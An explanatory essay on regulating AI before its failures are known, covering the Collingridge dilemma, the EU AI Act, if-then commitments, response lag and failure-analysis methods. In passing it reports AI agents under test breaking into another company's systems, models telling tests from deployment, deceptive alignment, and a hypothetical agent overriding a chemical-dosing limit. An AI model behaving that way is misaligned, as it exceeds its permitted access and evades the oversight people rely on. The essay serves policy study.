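# Describing AI failures in advance so that regulators can respond early

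## Why is it hard to regulate a technology before its direction is known?

Governments regulate technologies through laws, licences, technical standards and inspections, mostly to protect people from harms that the makers would not prevent on their own. For an established technology such as the passenger lift, regulators can draw on more than a century of accidents. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a short record, and the most capable general-purpose models, which researchers call frontier AI, change from one year to the next. Regulators faced this kind of difficulty with new technologies long before AI. One proposal is to describe in advance the specific ways in which an AI system, or the oversight of it, could go wrong. These descriptions of *failure modes* are meant to help regulators recognise the early signs sooner and have a response ready.

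### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, slow and difficult. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma.

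Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later those effects were well known, but cars had become very hard to change. Croy restates this reasoning as a formal dilemma. Trying to control a technology by predicting its consequences fails because early predictions are unreliable, and reacting to the consequences as they unfold fails because the technology has by then become rigid.

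More research in the early years would be of limited help, because some of the missing facts do not exist yet. The legal scholar Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects emerge only as companies turn it into products and sell them widely, and as people adjust their behaviour around them. In 1908, for example, there were no car-dependent suburbs to study. Parson also notes that the evidence is lopsided, because the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and open to capture by private parties, while the harms tend to come late and fall on many people at once.

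The later rigidity is called *lock-in*, the growth of investment, habits and interests that makes a technology (or a rule) hard to change. Collingridge's word for it was entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, and companies and users acquire a stake in keeping things as they are. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) identifies some less familiar causes in his books. Competitors may race to perfect one design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts committed to a design deflect criticism of it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In Collingridge's example, energy planners expect demand to grow and build power stations to meet it, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the forecast seems to have been right.

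The dilemma is better treated as a tension whose strength varies from case to case. Read literally, it implies that no society can control any technology, and Parson thinks experience has refuted that. Industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. He attributes this partly to the fact that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm, so a regulator who understands a pollutant can limit it whatever machine it comes from. The possible accidents with nuclear reactors and airliners were harder to analyse, but the operators were few and technically competent, and almost nobody opposed strict safety rules in principle. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge never said precisely what he meant by "early" and "late".

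### Slow laws and thin evidence

Writers on AI policy often mention the dilemma together with the *pacing problem*, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and very slow courts. As a result, he says, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight.

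The Collingridge dilemma seems to be different from the pacing problem, or at least it is useful to keep the two separate. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write about cars. Slow lawmaking and lack of knowledge also need different remedies. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, instead regards the dilemma as "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation better, saying that the pacing problem compounds the dilemma.

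A more recent term, the *evidence dilemma*, comes from a series of scientific assessments that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The later wording adds a danger that the usual short version of Collingridge's dilemma leaves out. Once companies have built their compliance departments around a bad rule, it can become entrenched, just as a bad technology can. How much evidence a regulator should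 require before acting is a separate and heated dispute.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Regulators can lack knowledge about a technology in several ways, and these call for different responses. If a regulator knows the *n* ways a failure can turn out, with their probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and harms *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, it can compare the expected harm, *p*₁*h*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ, with the cost of a rule.

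Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities. Invented details are roughly this kind of problem for a hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient records. The hospital can check a thousand summaries against the records, count the errors and decide whether the rate is tolerable.

Under *uncertainty*, people can name the outcomes but have no agreed probabilities. For example, nobody had a defensible estimate in 2025 of how likely it was that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out this possibility.

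Under *ignorance*, the list of outcomes is incomplete, so even *n* is unknown. A company that begins to train a larger model is partly in this state, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and people outside the company will later find uses for them. Collingridge thought that decisions about young technologies are made under ignorance, and Croy reports that he rejected attempts to save the usual calculation by improving the probabilities. The term *deep uncertainty* covers both of the harder conditions, in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the outcomes themselves.

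A written description of a failure can turn a little ignorance into uncertainty, because it adds the failure to the list of known possible outcomes without giving its probability.

### The EU AI Act and the model without a purpose

The European Union's AI Act illustrates these difficulties. The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 relied mainly on a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use that its provider specifies. A system intended to sort job applications, score borrowers or mark exams counted as high-risk, and the provider had to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. The proposal had no separate rules for a model with no particular purpose.

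OpenAI had already released such a model, GPT-3, in 2020. It could draft, translate and summarise text on request. A company selling access to a model like that could say it had no high-risk use in mind. The duties might then fall on a small firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool and knew little about how the model had been trained.

National governments had noticed the AI Act's gap on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT drew wide attention to it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member states, circulated a draft that mentioned general-purpose AI but left it largely outside the law. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the member states adopted a position, most of it drafted before the release, that would extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and leave the details to a later act. In June 2023 the European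 Parliament went further, voting for duties on the developers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules, and negotiators did not reach a deal until December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The negotiators had added a chapter on general-purpose models. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep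 the model secure.

The Act's drafters were only partly taken by surprise. The technology was in plain view in 2021, but they didn't foresee that one product would soon serve millions of people for thousands of purposes, so that purpose would no longer be a useful basis for regulation. After that, the delay was mostly due to the time lawmaking took, and the new duties applied two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. The EU was also lucky that the Act was still a draft, because negotiators could insert a chapter into it. A year or two later, they would have had to reopen a finished law.

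The drafters had tried to prevent this kind of ageing. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's effort to make its rules "future-proof", chiefly through technology neutrality, which means regulating uses and effects without tying the law to a particular technique. The 2021 text was fairly neutral about techniques, but its weak point was an assumption about products. Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European experts about AI governance in two rounds of questionnaires in mid-2024, and the panel came to think that the durability of AI rules depends more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. The panel was small and had hardly anyone from industry, so this is only informed opinion, but it suggests that better drafting alone would not have been enough.

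### Collingridge's own remedy

Collingridge also advised people who cannot foresee the results of a decision to prefer options that are easy to correct, though many who cite the dilemma leave this out. A decision is easy to correct, in the definition that Croy quotes, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is normal in human affairs. Decision-makers should therefore spend less effort on proving a choice right beforehand and more on finding out when it is wrong.

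In practice this favours many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs when the cost of a later correction is unknown, and keeping several technical options open at once. The same reasoning applies to how a company releases an AI model. It can offer a new model to a limited group of users through its own servers, watch what happens, and withdraw the model if necessary. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot recall the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once it has published them. Open publication benefits researchers and small firms, but it counts as irreversible under Collingridge's test.

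The same test applies to rules. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, so an error in that number is fairly easy to fix. Eguiluz and colleagues see the Act's *regulatory sandboxes*, supervised settings in which developers can test a system with the authorities before selling it, as a broader answer to the dilemma. The idea fits Collingridge well because it reveals errors early. However, their case rests largely on the design of the law and on comparisons with aviation and medicines, and a sandbox suits a product with a definite use better than a model whose users will invent its uses later.

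Genus and Stirling think that even sympathetic readers have drawn too little from Collingridge's work. In their reading, he wanted technologies to be monitored and kept correctable, but he also cared about who gets to notice the errors. Experts who depend on an industry or a ministry tend towards optimism, and one dominant authority can mislead a whole field. They cite the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling therefore call for inclusion, openness and diversity in decisions about technology, alongside reversibility and small steps. They acknowledge that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect or how to give them real influence, and that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems that need fast, large changes, such as climate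 change.

Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and early on nobody can say how much to spend. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew that fumes needed monitoring. Collingridge replied that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, without predicting how it will interact with the world. Croy answers that flexibility is worth paying for only if the likely mistakes are bad enough, and judging that requires a prediction. Liebert and Schmidt worry that Collingridge's criteria, applied strictly, could stop the development of new technologies altogether.

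Croy seems right that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and reliable forecasting, and that a society should keep at least some correctable options among those it pursues. A regulator in this position needs only enough foresight to know what to watch and where to spend resources on keeping the ability to reverse course. A good list of failure modes might provide that much. Parson reaches a compatible conclusion from the legal side, arguing that if officials must impose controls while they know little, they must also be able to tighten or loosen them as they learn. This is the idea behind adaptive regulation.

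### What is different about AI

Parson counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different dangers. A rule written for AI as a whole can easily restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones. General-purpose models make this problem worse because the same system that writes ordinary software can help write malware, and its risks depend heavily on how people use it.

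Speed is the other obvious difference. In an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the assessment was badly out of date in less than a year.

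In the car example, everyone was equally ignorant, but developers of frontier AI may hold test results and usage data that regulators have never seen. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have incentives to keep important information to themselves. A law can require them to disclose what they know, but disclosure can't resolve the uncertainty that companies and regulators share. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

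Many other features of AI are familiar from earlier technologies. Steam power and electricity were also general-purpose technologies, and chemical and drug companies have long had trade secrets. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres. This is the sort of large, specialised investment that Collingridge associated with nuclear power, and it will probably create similar lock-in. Many of the harms, such as fraud, blackmail and computer intrusion, were crimes before language models existed, so a regulator can already describe these failures with some confidence.

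## How would describing a failure in advance speed up the response?

When an AI system goes wrong in a new way, regulators have to find out what is happening, whose job it is to deal with it and what they can do. The harm may grow in the meantime. People who favour describing failures in advance want regulators to do some of this work beforehand. Researchers quoted in the AI policy newsletter Transformer have proposed a "blueprint" that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to candidate policy responses. The conditions could be particular model capabilities or harms.

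The argument has five premises:

1. After a failure begins, regulators spend part of their time on questions they could have answered beforehand.
2. People can foresee at least some failures well enough to answer those questions.
3. When such a failure comes, officials will remember the prepared answers and have the power to act on them.
4. An earlier response prevents a worthwhile amount of harm.
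5. The preparation costs less than the harm it prevents, even counting false alarms, in which people act against a harm that would not have come.

If the premises are true, it follows easily enough that regulators should describe those failures now and agree on responses to them. The evidence on whether people can foresee AI's failures comes from the record of forecasting, and the evidence on whether officials use what they have prepared comes largely from earlier technologies. The claims about time and harm are easier to examine on their own.

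### Where the time goes

The *response lag* is the time from the start of a failure until a corrective measure takes effect. It has five stages, which often overlap: detecting the failure, recognising what it is, deciding what to do, gaining the authority to do it, and carrying it out.

The US government's response to al-Qaeda before 11 September 2001 is one of the most fully reconstructed examples of a late response. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, helps show what delays a response, although most AI failures will not involve an enemy hiding the evidence.

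People who have a description of a failure know which observations to collect, which can speed up *detecting*. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never drew up a list of signs that someone planned to use an airliner as a weapon, which could have included suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. Nobody had asked the agencies to look for this, so they did not recognize a July 2001 FBI report about suspicious flight students in Arizona as a warning. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) recommends reporting systems that let policymakers learn of AI failures and harms after a product's release. A list of described failures would help people decide what to report.

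However well a company has described a failure in advance, it still needs logs and monitoring to recognise the failure when it happens. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, gives an example in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

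*Recognising* is a separate step because people can have the right fact and miss its meaning. In late August 2001, officials briefed the CIA director on the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The news had no effect on the warning system, which, according to the 9/11 Commission, was not tuned to pick up its significance. A written scenario of a suicide hijacking could have shown officials why the arrest mattered. But Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings. A regulator with descriptions of five hundred AI failures on file might have the same problem.

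Officials can *decide* faster if they have worked out the options and debated their downsides beforehand, when they have more time to think. The Commission found that the options two presidents received against al-Qaeda were narrow and unimaginative. But officials can't settle everything in advance, because the downsides of switching off an AI service depend on who relies on it by then. They can also have a good plan and still decide to wait. The Commission remarks that governments find it hardest to make a major effort while the problem still seems minor.

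*Gaining authority* can be the longest stage. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the President, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear resolution. It had exposed a gap in authority three years before the September 11 attacks, but nobody filled it. Where officials need a new law, this stage can last for years, as it did with the EU's AI Act. A description alone gives officials no new power, but a legislature that accepts it can grant them a conditional power before they need it.

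*Carrying out* a measure may mean building something that does not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of *if-then commitments*, discusses this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. A company that expects a capability in a certain number of years can hire people and start on the safeguards now. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that its security and safety teams had greatly increased their hiring for this reason, though this is modest evidence because it is the company's own account. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the aim as a "forcing function", meaning that companies would hurry because falling short of a published standard would be embarrassing. But some work cannot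 be sped up by scheduling it. In 2024 Karnofsky called it an open problem to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, with no guarantee of a solution by any date.

### What a shorter lag is worth

Suppose a new kind of AI-assisted fraud costs its victims £1 million in its first month, and the monthly cost doubles every four months. If regulators take 24 months to stop it, the monthly cost doubles six times, to £64 million. If they take 12 months, it doubles three times, to £8 million. In general, if monthly harm doubles every *d* months, a response time of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(*L*/*d*). Halving the response time in this example therefore cuts the final monthly cost to an eighth, and the total losses before the fraud is stopped to about a ninth.

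In an invented example, the 24 months might consist of two for detecting the failure, three for recognising it, four for deciding what to do, ten for gaining authority and five for carrying out the decision. A good description might cut recognising and deciding to a month each. The lag would then be 19 months, and the harm would still grow about 27-fold. To reduce the lag to 12 months, the legislature would also have to grant most of the powers beforehand, cutting the authority stage from ten months to three. Regulators may therefore gain rather little if they only work on recognising failures sooner and the law stays the same.

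Covid-19 in Britain in March 2020 is a real case of fast-growing harm. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, modelling shows that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* gives this as a reduction of 48 per cent, so in the model the week's delay roughly doubled the deaths. The lockdown modelled did not happen, but the size of the effect is plausible for an epidemic. The Inquiry also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so an early response can be milder as well as more effective.

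It is much less clear that harm from AI grows like this. The closest measurement is probably from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months, and two later models exceeded both trends. But these estimates measure capability, and harm could grow more slowly because defenders use the same models, or faster because criminals share a method that works. Harm also can't double forever, since a fraud eventually runs short of new victims. If harm doubled only every two years, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 would reduce the final monthly harm by less than a third.

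Responding faster doesn't reduce the damage from a single sudden disaster. If an attacker releases a pathogen made with a model's help, or an AI agent wrecks a control system in an afternoon, the damage is the same whether new rules arrive in 12 months or 24. A quick response might prevent a second disaster, but only prevention, or action on a step that has to come before the disaster, would help with the first.

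Describing a failure in advance can speed up the response by identifying an early sign to watch for. A hijacker planning to crash an airliner had to find a pilot who was willing to die, and the 9/11 Commission believes that an analysis from the attackers' side would soon have identified this constraint. Anyone watching for it would have been looking at flight schools months before the attack. With AI, a comparable early sign is a dangerous capability that appears in a company's closed model before it appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June 2026, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. In the institute's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A defensive plan that takes eight months to carry out might have been ready in time in early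 2025, but by mid-2026 it would have been late.

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for harms that people can prevent. He thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be better to notice them and react. This is a limitation, because a faster reaction helps most when harm is growing. Describing these harms in advance can still help, but the warning sign would more likely be a count of incidents than a test of a model.

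### What a usable description contains

The warning that "AI could help terrorists build weapons" is too vague to prepare for, because nobody could say what would count as its beginning. In his Carnegie Endowment article, Karnofsky turns this worry into a commitment specific enough to debate. His material can be divided into six parts that any usable description needs.

| Part | The weapons example |
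|---|---|
| Mechanism | A model takes the place of the human expert whom an untrained attacker would otherwise need as an adviser on chemical or biological weapons. |
| Warning sign | In tests, the model answers the practical questions of people doing comparable but harmless laboratory work about as well as an expert does. |
| Threshold | With the model's help, someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, about $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10 per cent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. |
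| Who acts | The developer, or a regulator if the commitment has legal force. |
| What they do | They offer the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and protect its weights from theft by terrorists. Until they can do both, they neither release nor store the model. |
| What would show it wrong | Novices who can consult a human expert do no better at the laboratory work than novices who cannot. |

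Nobody can run the experiment that the threshold refers to, because it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Testers instead use easier tasks and leave a margin for error, so wording the threshold and designing the test are separate problems. Karnofsky offers the 10 per cent figure only as an example.

A description of a failure can easily leave out what would show that the danger is smaller than expected. Karnofsky describes experiments in which a human expert plays the role of a future AI model and advises one group of novices over a chat service, while a control group works without the expert. He expects the experiments mainly to reveal which steps are hardest, but says they might also test whether the basic account of the danger is right. If expert advice made no difference, a model that gives such advice would be much less worrying. He also notes that strict controls on materials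 and DNA synthesis could make the weapons infeasible even for someone with good advice. If a description includes such conditions, regulators have a reason to withdraw a bad rule before it becomes entrenched.

Easterly is more specific about who should act. She proposes a weekly council where AI companies and US security officials would examine incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official, who would have to decide what to do next and could order further testing or convene an emergency response. Even a very precise warning sign can fail to prompt action if nobody in particular has to respond to it.

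### Unlikely failures

A failure can be worth describing even if it will probably never happen. Suppose that writing a description and keeping it up to date costs *c*, and that the description would save *s* if the failure happened. The work pays for itself if the probability of the failure is greater than *c*/*s*. If the description costs £2 million and would save £1 billion, the probability needs to be only just above 0.2 per cent. Regulators who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it is higher than that.

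Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, several American officials had imagined something similar and then discounted it. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone had used these scenarios to draw up a list of warning signs and defences. It listed several measures a serious study could have suggested, including stronger cockpit doors.

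The 1999 analysts also had many other unlikely scenarios that did not come true. Each one takes up some attention, and a detailed scenario is always less probable than the general worry behind it. Karnofsky answers that many threats call for the same safeguards. Strong security for model weights would help against several described dangers and perhaps against some that nobody has thought of. An unlikely scenario may therefore justify an afternoon's writing or a cheap test, but an expensive restriction needs a much stronger case. Sceptics can accept an if-then commitment for the same reason, because if they are right that the capability will not appear, the commitment mainly requires running the tests.

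### Acting on the same sign

So far the benefit has been saved time. A description that many people share might also make it easier for them to act together.

The best-known reasoning for this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, although he drew a different conclusion from it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people trying to look calm while they check how others are reacting, when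 the others are doing the same.

In his view, a fire alarm works mainly by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone knows there may be a fire, and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can) would never have such an alarm, because people could dispute every sign that it was coming. He concluded that people should start working on safety without waiting for one.

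Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and people sitting among actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people waited when they heard an alarm, then readily obeyed someone in a vest who told them to go. Her evidence is informal, but she seems right that people leave largely because of authority and prior agreement. People who write an evacuation rule long before any fire do not look frightened, and those who follow it later can say they are only following the rule. She also observes that fire alarms exist because people built them, and that AI may lack one only because nobody has built it.

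Describing a failure in advance and agreeing on a response is an attempt to build an alarm. It is more modest than the alarm Yudkowsky had in mind, which would have signalled that general intelligence was ten, five or two years away. People can more easily agree on whether a model has passed a particular test, though they may still dispute what the result means.

Competition probably holds AI companies back more than embarrassment does. A company that delays a product alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it will be more willing to delay if it expects them to respond to the same warning sign. With a shared description, each company knows what the others have promised to do, but they may break the promise. Karnofsky allows for this with an "escape clause", under which a company may abandon its commitments if a competitor that ignores such commitments is close to building a more capable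 model. The clause is understandable in a voluntary promise, but it weakens the promise most when competition is intense. He thinks regulation, and probably international coordination, will eventually be necessary.

### Standards that shift

Written descriptions also set a standard before people have a strong interest in changing it. Once a company earns money from a capability and customers use it every day, people stop seeing it as a warning.

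Michael Dickens's *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests a way to correct for this even where nobody wrote anything down, which is to imagine what conditions for a pause someone might have written in 2020. His three examples are that AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, that it breaks out of containment in a toy example, and that it shows some agentic capability, meaning the ability to pursue a goal over many steps. He says models have now met or nearly met all three, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. To those who doubt that models have reached these milestones, he replies that restraint is warranted once a system looks potentially dangerous, even before anyone is sure that it is.

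One reply is that the old criteria may have been badly chosen. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" is a very low bar, since it would cover a program that books a train ticket. People often misjudge which achievements will matter. Yudkowsky recounts that some people once expected a computer to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mostly showed that a computer could play chess well by narrow methods. He adds that such mistakes are to be expected, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Karnofsky likewise warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two.

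Dickens also chose his conditions after the events, which weakens them. Someone who imagines the worries of 2020 today will naturally think of the ones that came true. A list written in 2020 would be better evidence of what people considered alarming then, and it would probably include some conditions that no model has met. Dickens also admits that nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate, so his commitment has clear conditions for a response but leaves the response itself largely undefined.

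People who stop worrying about a capability may have learned something reassuring, or they may just have got used to it. It is easier to tell which if they have a dated description of the failure that says what evidence would prove it wrong. In the weapons example, a finding that expert advice does not help novices would be a good reason to relax the threshold, but the cost of delaying a profitable model would not. Regulators could require a company that relaxes a criterion to publish the old wording beside the new, with the evidence that led to the change.

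## How well can AI's failures be foreseen?

Describing a failure in advance helps only if somebody can foresee it. Engineers in other industries have tried for decades to predict failures methodically, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods. Some warnings about AI are also now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The standard engineering method for foreseeing failures is *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces it to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s. A team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. As *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* explains,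 the team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number* and treats the failure with the highest number as the most urgent.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to the training that developers use to make a model behave well, such as rewarding answers that human reviewers like. The failure mode is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The cause is that the training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds observable signals and controls to each entry. It also covers failures outside the model, such as a change in a tool the model relies on, or staff who do not know whom to alert.

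The scoring is the weakest part of the method. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent manage its network. The agent might cut off the wrong households, which the company's engineers score 7 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection. It might also override a limit on chemical dosing and poison the supply, which they score 10, 2 and 5.

- Wrong disconnections: 7 × 6 × 8 = 336
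- Poisoned supply: 10 × 2 × 5 = 100

Wrong disconnections are rated more than three times as urgent as a mass poisoning. If the other scores stayed the same, the engineers would have to raise the likelihood of poisoning from 2 to 7 to move it to the top of the list. A company that had time to deal only with failures that scored above 200 would never address the poisoning risk.

This happens because the scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as quantities. *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance*, which uses the method on farms, calls this an arbitrary "promotion" of the scale. A severity of 10 is not simply twice as bad as a 5, and a failure that kills one person may get the same 10 as a failure that kills thousands. In the likelihood scale that *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes,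 the lowest score is for failures that occur less than 0.01 per cent of the time and the highest is for those above 5 per cent, so a difference of at least 500-fold in frequency becomes a tenfold difference in score.

In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a fault that can kill the customer (10 × 8 × 3) and one that causes a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both get a risk priority number of 240. Car makers noticed this problem, and older practice required attention to anything with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the total. The joint handbook of the American and German car industries has since replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority", which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection (VDA QMC, *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook*, 2023). Anyone who ranks AI failures should probably do the same, or keep the catastrophic ones on a separate list.

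*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* acknowledges that the scores for medical AI are subjective, because reliable figures often do not exist. Better arithmetic would not supply those figures. Even hospitals with years of incident reports have trouble with this kind of analysis. For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two teams at a British hospital analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with direct observation, the views of other staff and the hospital's incident database. They concluded that hospitals should not rely on the method alone to set their safety priorities.

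FMEA also works from the parts upwards, and *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that the method cannot detect complex failures of a whole system. A hiring model, a job site and an applicant's writing assistant may each work as intended but together make it impossible to tell who is qualified. FMEA is still useful for making a first list of possible failures and for forcing engineers to say how they would notice each one.

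### Premortems and scenario exercises

A *premortem* is quicker and needs no scores. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each team member privately writes down every reason they can think of. They then read their reasons out in turn, and the leader revises the plan. The procedure lets people voice doubts that would otherwise seem disloyal.

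A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might. Collins checked the study for *The premortem* and found that it only counted the reasons and did not assess whether they were any good. It therefore does not support Klein's claim, which cites it, that people are 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons" for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. Klein's claim is the source of the statement, common in articles about premortems, that they make people 30 per cent better at foreseeing problems.

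Later experiments are more informative. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for locking down a campus during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. That is a benefit only if people were overconfident to start with, which they often are. A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff comes closer to measuring foresight. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan, taken from a real case, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the answers. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were better at finding the severe, unexpected problems that the real project had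 missed.

But knowing about a risk may not change what people do. Gandhi (2021) ran four studies, three with more than 600 participants each, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and pursuing a health goal. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they did not lead people to do more to improve their results, and they made people's explanations of those results more self-serving. The participants worked individually online for small stakes, so a regulator's staff might behave differently. Still, a list of failures may not lead to action unless an official has to respond to it.

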